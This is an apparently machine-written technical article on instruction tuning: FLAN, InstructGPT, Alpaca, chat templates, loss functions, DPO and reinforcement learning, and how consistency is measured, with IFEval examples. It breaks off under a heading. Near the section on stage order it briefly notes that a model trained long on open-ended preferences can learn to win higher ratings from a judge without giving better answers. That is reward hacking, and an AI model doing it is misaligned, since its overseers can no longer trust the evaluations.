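# Instruction Tuning and the Consistency of Language Model Responses

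## What instruction tuning is for, and what "consistent" can mean

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests. Developers start with a model that has learned only to continue text, collect requests paired with good answers, and train the model further on those pairs until it answers requests. Much of the consistency of chat assistants comes from this step, though how much depends on what "consistent" means. A consistent model may attempt every kind of task, give the same answer however the user words the question, or write everything in one recognisable voice, and it can do any of these without the others.

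### One request, two models

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the purpose of instruction tuning with the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A tuned model gives the recipe, whereas a model that only continues text may add "Give me a recipe for cake", because the request could easily be one line in a list of similar ones.

In a real example from January 2022, the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, in a few sentences. GPT-3, introduced by OpenAI in 2020, responded with four more requests, which The Decoder reprinted: explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, responded with one sentence about people who went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back. Jan Leike, who then led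 alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were "text on a random webpage".

Both models work by the same mechanism. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, which starts with a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In Barolo's example, the model might follow "The study found that" with "participants" (8%), "women" (6%), "students" (3%) or one of thousands of less likely tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This is called next-token prediction, and a model trained only to do this is a base model. A base model treats a request like any other text and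 continues it with something likely to come next. On the web, a request is sometimes followed by an answer, sometimes by another request, and sometimes by a complaint that the question is in the wrong forum.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, which changes its numerical parameters and therefore the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with responses. The tuned model still predicts one token at a time, but an answer is now the most likely text to follow a request.

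In a finished product, the prompt usually contains more than the user's words. Whoever deploys the model can place standing instructions, known as the system prompt, before the conversation. A shop might use one to keep its assistant's answers brief and limited to orders and returns.

Consistency also depends on how the software picks each token. It can always take the most probable one, in which case identical prompts should give identical text. More often it draws at random, and a setting called the sampling temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. The software replaces each probability $p$ with $p^{1/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. In the example above, "participants" is then about 2.7 times as likely as "students", compared with 7.1 times at $\tau = 0.5$ and 1.6 times at $\tau = 2$. Barolo notes that some newer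 models, including GPT-5, no longer offer this setting, so their users cannot use it to reduce variation.

### From worked examples to users' requests

Before instruction tuning, the standard way to get a language model to do a task was to fine-tune it for that task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, showed how well a model could do tasks using only a prompt, with its parameters unchanged. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction in plain language.

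Few-shot prompting uses the base model's tendency to continue patterns. After several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, the likeliest continuation of a new English sentence is its translation. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. So the base model could do well on some tasks from an instruction alone, but users who wanted its best work had to write their request as a pattern to complete. Researchers still prompt base models this way. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares base and tuned models, and gives the base models three worked examples because they do not reliably follow instructions without them.

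In 2021 several groups tried training on the instructions themselves. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, reused instructions that researchers had written for crowdworkers, people hired online to produce and label data. These instructions described the task and what to avoid, and gave good and bad examples. The collection covered 61 tasks and 193,000 input-output pairs. The group trained a model called BART on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest, where it did 19% better with instructions than without.

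Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, instead wrote instructions for more than 60 existing datasets. They called the method "instruction tuning" and placed it between fine-tuning and prompting. It changes the model's parameters using example answers, as fine-tuning does, but produces a single model that users can direct in words, as they do when prompting, including on kinds of task that were absent from the training. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), produced around the same time by a large group of universities and companies, introduced a similar model, T0.

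All of this material came from academic language tests, with tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, examined the requests that OpenAI's customers typed. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of them and brainstorming 11.2%, while classification made up 3.5% and answering questions from a supplied text 2.6%. OpenAI could not just collect such requests at first because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably having learned that it would not follow them. Contractors therefore wrote the first ones by hand, and later versions were trained on a mixture of contractors' and customers' prompts, about 13,000 in the supervised stage.

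A comparison by Ouyang and colleagues suggests that the source of the requests matters. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN data, which Wei's group had assembled, and on the T0 data, and had people compare the results with those of OpenAI's own supervised model on customers' prompts. The FLAN version won 29.8% of the comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%. InstructGPT won 73.4% against the same supervised model, but it had also gone through preference training, in which a model learns from people's judgements of which response is better, so that figure is weak evidence about the effect of the requests alone. The losses of the FLAN and T0 versions are better evidence, since all the models in those comparisons had only supervised training. OpenAI's model had an advantage because its training prompts and the test prompts came from the same service, though from different customers. This is a weaker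 objection for a company whose product is that service. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that academic tasks do not fully represent how people use language models, and announced that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its service.

ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and, according to Hewitt and colleagues, drew other developers' attention to the same kind of data, built around goals that users might have. They also note that developers increasingly mix instruction data into the original training. A model released as "base" may therefore already be partly tuned, which complicates comparisons between base and tuned models.

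### Three properties under one name

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2019 to 2025 and finds no agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers make up their own definitions, some leave the term undefined, and some of the definitions contradict each other. Most of the types in the survey concern what a model asserts or decides, such as whether it affirms both a statement and its negation or applies different moral standards to similar cases. For instruction tuning, it helps to separate task consistency, wording consistency and stylistic coherence.

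**Task consistency** means that the model treats every kind of request as something to carry out. The base model in the tiramisu example lacks it. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models six multiple-choice tests with four options per question, and instructed each model to reply with only the number of the right option. The base version of Mistral Nemo averaged 24%, about the same as guessing, and the instruction-tuned version averaged 63%. The base model probably had a fair amount of the knowledge but did not apply it to the request, since tuning is unlikely to have taught it that much science and history.

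**Wording consistency** means that requests with the same meaning get equivalent answers. The standard definition comes from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), which tested an older type of model that fills in gaps in sentences. Such a model is inconsistent if it completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC, because they cannot both be true. For a fact with $n$ wordings, the paper measures consistency as the share of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of wordings for which the two predictions agree.

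Measuring this in a chat model takes some care, because a model that samples at random can give different responses to the same wording. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) separates the effect of sampling from the effect of wording. It covered 42 models and 30 queries in several paraphrases, with 20 responses to each prompt, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to the original and a paraphrase. Most of the difference between responses to two wordings was therefore also present between responses to one wording. The score measures general resemblance, so two long answers that differ only in naming NBC or ABC would probably be rated nearly identical. Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem, because, as *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) explains, it guarantees the same response to the same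 input but does not make responses to similar inputs similar.

**Stylistic coherence** means that answers to different requests read as if one author had written them, with changes of register (the variety of language that suits a situation) where the request calls for them. A legal letter and a birthday message should not sound alike. Uniformity, where a model writes everything in one flat style, is easier to achieve but less useful. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares model-written English texts with human ones along several dimensions of style. A base model, LLaMA 3.1, matched the human texts most closely overall, while some texts from an instruction-tuned model clustered at almost the same level. This suggests that tuning can reduce a model's stylistic range.

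A hypothetical example shows how a model can have some of these properties without the others. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia in five equally plain wordings. The model answers Canberra every time, but once as a single word, once as a bulleted list under a heading, once in a breezy sentence with an exclamation mark, once in a stiff encyclopedic paragraph and once surrounded by apologies. It has followed all five requests and its wording consistency is perfect, yet the answers read as if five different people wrote them. A second model answers in the same calm sentence each time but names Sydney in one of the five. Its style is consistent, but its wording consistency is no longer perfect. Six of the ten pairs of answers agree, so the measure from Elazar and colleagues gives 60%, although 80% of the answers are right.

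### Consistent and wrong

If the second model had named Sydney all five times, it would have scored 100% for consistency and zero for accuracy. For comparison, Elazar and colleagues included a rule that always gives the most common answer for a type of fact, so it names the same city as everyone's birthplace. The rule is perfectly consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, the most consistent of the real models, gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of wordings and was right 48.1% of the time. It was right under every wording for only 29.5% of the facts, which is arguably the most relevant figure for someone who intends to rely on the answers.

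The same thing happens with released models. In the multiple-choice tests of Lunardi and colleagues, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that kept the same answer across paraphrases tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the correlation was +0.79. They suggest that weak models may repeat an answer regardless of the wording because they understand little of the question, but acknowledge that this does not explain why the most consistent of these models are also the least accurate. A simpler explanation may be that some models printed the same option number whatever the question was. Six of the 34 models, including the Mistral Nemo base model, averaged 24% accuracy, and their scores on each test match to within about a percentage point, as one would expect if all six did this. They would then have perfect wording consistency but no task consistency.

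High consistency is not always desirable, even when the answers are good. Novikova and colleagues point out that lower consistency can make output more varied and original, which is what people want when brainstorming. Someone who asks a model twice for birthday party ideas gains nothing from the second request if it returns the same five ideas.

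## The training procedure: data, chat format and loss

Instruction tuning needs a base model and a dataset of requests paired with answers. Developers put each pair into a fixed format, train the model to predict the answers, and keep one of the resulting versions. Several choices in this process affect how consistent the model becomes, starting with who writes the answers.

### Where the pairs come from

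For FLAN, in 2021, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. Each template turned a row of data into a request. For a dataset of labelled film reviews, most templates would ask in different words whether the review is positive, and up to three would reverse the task and ask for a review. They picked a template at random for each example and used at most 30,000 examples per dataset so that the largest datasets would not dominate. When a task had a fixed set of answers, the request listed them, because a model can otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying yes.

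This produces about 600 kinds of request, all academic. The answers are mostly short and follow the format of their dataset. A model can learn from them to give the kind of answer requested, but they contain hardly any prose from which it could learn a voice.

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI had about 40 contractors write the answers by hand. The requests were closer to real use than FLAN's, but people write differently, and only training and written guidelines kept the contractors' answers consistent. *Large Language Models (2026)*, an overview for engineers, lists two further weaknesses of human supervision: the labellers are not representative, and the data is almost entirely in English.

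Writing by hand is also slow. Later in 2022, a method called Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to produce its own training data. Researchers wrote 175 tasks, showed the model a few at a time and let it continue the list, then had it answer the new tasks and discarded near-duplicates. The method uses a base model's tendency to follow one request with another, the same tendency that makes it a poor assistant. For Alpaca (2023), Stanford researchers used a version of the procedure with a stronger model from OpenAI, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on the resulting 52,000 pairs. As Hewitt and colleagues recall, Alpaca followed instructions surprisingly well for the time, and soon afterwards a project called LIMA got strong results from only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs.

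One model generated all of Alpaca's answers, so they are similar in length, layout and phrasing, probably more so than answers written by forty contractors would be. The requests were also generated by a model, which is a drawback because models tend to produce typical tasks.

These recipes are no longer current, although some of their data is still in use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which published all the training data and code. The supervised data for the family's chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, contains 89,981 requests from FLAN, about 4% of the total, and 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

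The same group tested what each source contributes in an experiment on the older OLMo 2. They started from a mixture of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 of one kind at a time. Adding FLAN raised the score on BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning problems, from 29.5 to 35.0, but left the score at 5.8 on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer to an open-ended request with a reference model's answer. Adding WildChat raised AlpacaEval to 19.2 and BigBenchHard only to 30.7. These results fit OpenAI's comparison on customers' prompts, and they are cleaner evidence because the test requests did not come from the trainer's own service.

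Models now write most of the answers. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a recipe from Amazon, used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. They trace the answers to at least a dozen models from several companies, so the data again has many authors, unlike Alpaca's. These models leave traces in their answers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on an open model from Switzerland, found that some answers in a multilingual dataset contained the name of another model, EuroLLM. They had several models write new answers under a system prompt that named the assistant Apertus. Ettinger's group filtered out answers that mentioned other developers and replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Habits of phrasing are much harder to find and remove than names, which a program can search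 for.

A model can also learn the wrong behavior from training data whose answers are nearly all the same. In one set of questions about images, Xu and colleagues counted 52,944 yes-or-no answers, of which 97.6% were "yes". A model can do well on that data by answering "yes" every time, though they did not measure whether theirs had learned to do so. A related problem involves tools, which are outside programs, such as a calculator, that the model can call. If tools appear only in examples that use them, the model never learns when not to use them. To fix this, the group added lists of tools to 131,557 conversations that did not need any.

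Only about 30,000 of Apertus's 3.7 million text examples have three or more turns. The model is therefore trained on very few replies from late in a conversation, which gives it little evidence for learning to keep the same manner throughout a long chat.

Before training, developers remove examples that overlap with the tests they plan to use. Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 examples, most because they shared eight-word phrases with test questions.

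### Role tags and the end of a turn

A language model reads a single stream of tokens, so a conversation needs markers to show who is speaking. Hewitt and colleagues mark the speakers with a simple format, or chat template, from the Tulu project. It consists of a beginning-of-text token, a user tag, the instruction, an assistant tag, the response and an end token. When someone uses the finished model, software puts their message into the same template and stops after the assistant tag, which makes a response the most likely continuation.

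The words in the tags hardly matter, as long as an answer has followed the second tag in every training example. Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B" and reached the same conclusions. A model that hasn't been trained on the tags can do worse with them than without them. When Ettinger's group applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, plain prompts worked far better than the usual chat formatting, which the base model had hardly seen.

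After answering a question, a base model may well write the user's next question and answer that too. In the training examples, an end token follows every complete answer, so the tuned model learns to give that token a high probability when its answer is complete. The software stops generating when the token appears.

Templates have become more elaborate. The Apertus 1.5 template has separate tags for the system prompt, the developer, the user and the assistant, and the developer's message lists the available tools. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks about the weather in Bern. The assistant's turn contains reasoning, a call to a weather tool, the tool's reply and the answer to the user, in that order. Markers around the reasoning and the call let software separate them from the answer. The released models do not yet combine reasoning and tool calls in this way. If there is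 no system prompt, the template used in training still includes an empty block for it, so that no text from the user can occupy that position.

An earlier version of the template put tool replies in ordinary square brackets. The training software has to find where each reply begins and ends, because the model should read the replies without learning to write them. It could not do this reliably because the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, merges brackets with neighbouring characters into hundreds of different tokens.

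### The loss

The loss is a number that says how badly the model predicts the example answers, and training tries to make it smaller. Hewitt and colleagues define it as an average over the $k$ pairs in the data. For a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where the sum runs over all the pairs, each an instruction $x$ with its response $y$.

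The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the instruction and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so every token has a loss of its own. For a response with $T$ tokens,

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, their losses are 0.92, 0.22 and 0.69, which add up to 1.83 and average 0.61. The probability of the whole response is $0.4\times0.8\times0.5=0.16$. The model does not have to generate any text for this calculation. To get the second probability, the software supplies the first token from the example, even if the model gave a different token a higher probability.

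Training then changes the parameters to raise these probabilities. The direct push on the score of the correct token is proportional to $1-p$ (here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5), so tokens that the model already predicts well have little effect. If the probabilities later reached 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the average loss would be 0.32 and the probability of the whole response 0.38. The added probability is taken from other continuations, including other good answers. The loss counts only one text as correct for each example, so an equally good answer in different words is treated as an error. It also doesn't compare the answers to two wordings of a request, so some methods add a separate term that does.

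Some implementations sum the loss over tokens, and others average it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence (2026)*, which repeats part of the training of OLMo 2, averages the token losses and notes that Ai2's own run summed them. Averaging over a batch gives each token less weight when the batch contains more tokens.

In both cases, long answers influence training more than short ones. In the Rufus-Air data, mathematics makes up 12.7% of the examples but 29.4% of the tokens that count towards the loss, because its answers include long reasoning. General tool use, the largest category, makes up 39.6% of the examples but only 14.2% of those tokens. A developer who balances a mixture by counting examples may therefore get a quite different balance in training.

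The loss normally covers only the assistant's tokens. The model still receives the system prompt, the user's messages and the replies from tools as input, but the software masks them, giving them zero weight in the loss. Chang and colleagues started with 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion, or 60.8%, counted toward the loss. Masking seems reasonable because an assistant doesn't need to predict what users will ask, but it may not be the best choice. Hewitt and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shi and others in which training on both the instruction and the response gave better results.

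### Updating the weights and choosing a checkpoint

Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates the loss, works out how each weight affects it, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the change.

FLAN was trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of what its base model had been trained on. Supervised training has since grown much larger. Chang and colleagues trained on their 44.5 billion tokens three times, for a total more than 500 times that of FLAN.

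During training the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and developers have to decide which to keep. Wei and colleagues used the last one. Developers can also pick the checkpoint with the lowest loss on answers that were not in the training data, but this loss can be misleading. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that it got worse after one pass through the data, while people's ratings continued to improve. They trained for 16 passes and chose a checkpoint using a model that predicts human ratings. Loss and ratings can differ because the loss measures how well the model predicts one contractor's exact words, and users do not care whether an answer matches those words.

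Current practice relies mostly on test scores, with some human reading. For the reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates, tested the resulting models, and then asked the best candidates a set of questions and read the answers, which they call a "vibe test". This informal check is one of the few points in the procedure where someone looks at how the models answer as well as whether they are correct. The final supervised version was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

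Training can damage abilities that the tests don't measure. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus on texts of up to 16,384 tokens, after which the smaller model's score for finding information in texts of 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3. Its scores on short texts were unaffected, so testing only on short texts would have missed the drop. The team added a round of training on long texts and chose the checkpoint by testing at several lengths.

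### What now follows the supervised stage

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers. Most assistants then go through preference training and reinforcement learning. Post-training refers to all training after the base model, including SFT.

In preference training, as *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* puts it, the target is no longer a curated answer but a ranking of candidates. In OpenAI's version for InstructGPT, contractors ranked several answers to each prompt, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then raised the scores that this second model gave. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, does without the second model. For a request $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, its loss is

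$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket rises to 1.39, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63. Only the difference matters, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely.

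Training on preference pairs can improve a model even when SFT on the chosen answers alone makes it worse. Ettinger and colleagues took chosen answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and rejected ones from a very small model of the same family. Continuing SFT of a reasoning model on the chosen answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They suspect that SFT hurt because the chosen answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from, and that DPO helped because the contrast with much worse answers was still informative.

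In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones. In the simplest case, described in *Select and Improve (2026)*, the reward $R(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and training raises the average reward over the model's own answers. This suits requirements that a program can check. For Olmo 3, one program compares mathematical results with the known answer, another runs code on test cases, and a third checks whether the answer follows instructions such as a word limit, giving a reward of 1 only if it meets every condition.

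Suppose the model writes eight answers to a request and two pass, so the average reward is 0.25. In the version of the algorithm used for Olmo 3, each passing answer gets an advantage of $1-0.25=0.75$ and becomes more likely, while each failing one gets $0-0.25=-0.25$ and becomes less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the software drops the request.

An experiment with the smaller Apertus model suggests that the better obedience after reinforcement learning may come largely from training on the model's own answers, rather than from the checking program. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the model scored 80.2 after SFT and 85.8 after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of DPO directly after SFT. The model scored 80.0 when trained on a fixed set of answers from other models, and 86.1 when a judge model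 picked the best and worst of its own fresh answers, even though no program checked the instructions.

### A current open recipe: Olmo 3 Instruct

Olmo 3 Instruct uses 2,152,112 requests for SFT, 259,922 for DPO and 171,950 for reinforcement learning. About 29% of the reinforcement learning requests are general chat, where another model judges the answers because a simple program cannot check them. The table gives percentage scores after each stage for the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions. IFBench is like IFEval but uses kinds of instruction that were not in the training data. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and PopQA tests recall of facts.

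| Test | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 7B, RL | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO | 32B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

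The models already follow most simple checkable instructions after SFT. DPO hardly changes IFEval scores, which typically vary by about 0.9 points between runs, but it adds more than 20 points on AlpacaEval at both sizes. Reinforcement learning improves mathematics further but reverses part of the AlpacaEval gain (9.9 points in the larger model). It also lowers factual recall, which in the smaller model falls below its level after SFT. IFEval and IFBench measure a strict form of task consistency, since the model has to follow the request exactly. None of the tests in the table compares answers to different wordings of a request or checks whether the answers read as if one author had written them.

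The SFT columns include more than one round of supervised training. Ettinger and colleagues started the chat model from the supervised version of their reasoning model, which had been trained on about 2.3 million examples with the reasoning written out. In a trial with the 7B model, starting from that version raised scores by 3.3 points on average, and the answers were short and contained no leftover reasoning.

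In DPO data, chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, so a model learns from the pairs to be wordy. For chat and multi-turn examples, the group therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but people almost always preferred the shorter answers in the vibe tests, and the model was also better after reinforcement learning.

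Developers do not agree on the order of the stages. On the 7B reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues got an average of 74.1 with reinforcement learning after DPO and 71.9 with it straight after SFT, with one run of each. Apertus was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO. Chang and colleagues train first on rewards that are hard to cheat and last on open-ended preferences, because a model trained for a long time can learn to get higher ratings from a judge without giving better answers.

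The order of the training stages also affects the length of the finished model's answers. When Xu and colleagues trained the larger Apertus model, reinforcement learning cut the average chat answer from 367 tokens to 253, and the first round of DPO then nearly doubled it to 495.

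## Following instructions on tasks not seen in training

Training data cannot cover every kind of request that users will send, so a model with task consistency has to carry out kinds it was not trained on. Researchers test this by deliberately leaving some kinds out of the training data. For FLAN, in 2021, they left out whole types of academic task. Newer tests use small requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and choose types of requirement that the model was not trained on.

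### FLAN's held-out clusters

Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test one cluster, they tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the others. This is stricter than holding out single datasets, because a model tuned on several inference datasets has already learned most of what a new one requires. They also held out clusters too similar to the one under test. For example, they left out paraphrase datasets when they tested inference.

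The base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Given only an instruction, FLAN did better than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten datasets it did better than GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt. These counts slightly favor FLAN because, for each dataset, they use the instruction wording that scored best on a separate set of examples. They also compare models built on different base models. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT better isolates the effect of tuning, which improved results on most datasets in that comparison too.

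Tuning did not help on every task. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a word such as "it" refers to. In these tests, the model continues an unfinished text, such as "He put the ice cream in the oven, and soon it". A base model does this anyway, so an instruction adds almost nothing.

### What the gains depend on

Wei's group then varied the number of training clusters, the instructions and the size of the model. To test the number of clusters, they held out inference, commonsense reasoning and question answering without a supplied text, and trained on one to seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. They added the clusters in only one order, from most datasets to fewest, so the experiment does not show which clusters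 help most.

More recent evidence also favors breadth. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods for picking a small, high-quality part of a dataset. Training on the selected parts gave better results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset consistently did best on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the instructions mattered by training two versions without them. For a translation example, one version received only "The dog runs." and the French answer, while the other also received a label naming the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out clusters, so training on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. The version without labels was at a disadvantage because its training included no instructions, but the test did. The version with labels is a fairer comparison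 because they also tested it with labels, and it still did worse. Instructions may matter less in other kinds of data, however, since Hewitt and colleagues later got models to follow instructions by training on responses alone.

In the experiment on model size, tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters a lot on held-out tasks, but it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at them. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity.

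Later results make a fixed threshold unlikely. T0 improved at 11 billion parameters, and Google's Flan-T5 models (2022) improved at sizes well below 8 billion. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), Kung and Peng tuned a T5 model with only 770 million parameters and raised its accuracy on unseen classification tasks from 12.8% to 52%. They also raised the accuracy of LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, from 4.4% to 59.2%.

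Part of the disagreement may come from the models' starting points. Before tuning, only 27% of the T5 model's answers were among the permitted labels, so it could improve a great deal just by learning to answer with one of them. Wei's group gave their untuned model prompts designed for base models, which probably left less room for this kind of improvement.

### Learning the task or learning the answer format

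Kung and Peng suspected that much of the benefit of instruction tuning is of this kind. A model might learn to pick one of the listed labels while making little use of the instruction's description of what to decide.

One study used a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and sample answers, and tested models on tasks left out of training. In one task, the model reads a short story with two possible middles and answers 1 or 2 to indicate which makes the story incoherent. The researchers simplified this task's definition to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for free text, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested with these changes did almost as well as models given the full definitions, on both kinds of task.

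In a second experiment, they kept the definitions and replaced the sample answers in the training prompts with wrong ones in the right format. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. At 200 per task, the model trained with correct samples did slightly better.

They also calculated that picking a permitted label at random would be right 42.6% of the time. After training on one example per task, the tuned T5 model reached 43%, and 97% of its answers were now permitted labels, so nearly all of its improvement could have come from learning the answer format. With 200 examples per task it reached 52%, about nine points better than guessing, so more training did teach it something about the tasks.

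The experiment with definitions is weaker evidence than it appears, because each prompt also contained two worked examples. A model can often work out a task from two examples, as base models do, and then a definition adds little. The models did use the examples in their prompts, since wrong examples at test time lowered their scores. In FLAN's experiment without instructions, the prompts had no worked examples, and performance dropped substantially. But removing the instructions removed information about both format and meaning, so that experiment cannot separate their effects either.

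T0 had learned more about the tasks than about the format. On the same collection, only 65% of its classification answers were permitted labels, and its accuracy of 34.0% was worse than guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the permitted labels, accuracy rose to 51.3%.

The objection applies less to models tuned on open-ended requests, such as writing a birthday message for an aunt who has just retired, because a model can't answer these by guessing between labels like "1" and "2". Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, whose training pairs were mostly open-ended, without training it on their collection. Simplifying the definitions lowered its accuracy on classification from 45.1% to 41.7%. On free-text tasks, its score for overlap with the reference answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca was using the content of the definitions for those tasks. Some of this drop may have occurred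 because Alpaca had never seen simplified definitions in training. When they trained it on such definitions, its free-text score dropped by only 3 points. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and none trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so their results are weak evidence about current assistants.

### Instructions that a program can check

A model can fail an inference question on an academic task because it ignored the instruction or because it reasoned badly. Keeping to a word limit depends less on knowledge, so it is a better test of instruction following, and a program can check it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that each contain one or more instructions from a list of 25 types. These include using a keyword a certain number of times, writing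 an exact number of bullet points, avoiding commas and answering entirely in lowercase.

A short program checks whether the answer follows each instruction. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can fail a good answer. For example, if an email has to end with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks make it fail. Loose scoring therefore checks the original answer and seven versions made by removing the formatting marks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these. The answer passes if any of the eight does. This can also pass an answer that breaks the instruction, such as one that exceeds its word limit until a line is removed.

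The results can count instructions or whole prompts. Suppose one prompt has three instructions, of which the model follows two, and another has one, which it follows. It has then followed 75% of the instructions but satisfied only 50% of the prompts. In late 2023, under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions and satisfied 76.9% of prompts. A small version of Google's PaLM 2 satisfied 43.1%. (A later variant, IFEval++, alters the wording of the prompts, which brings in wording consistency.)

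The checking program tests only whether a response follows the instruction. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and an answer under that limit passes even if it names the wrong person.

### Constraint types that training left out

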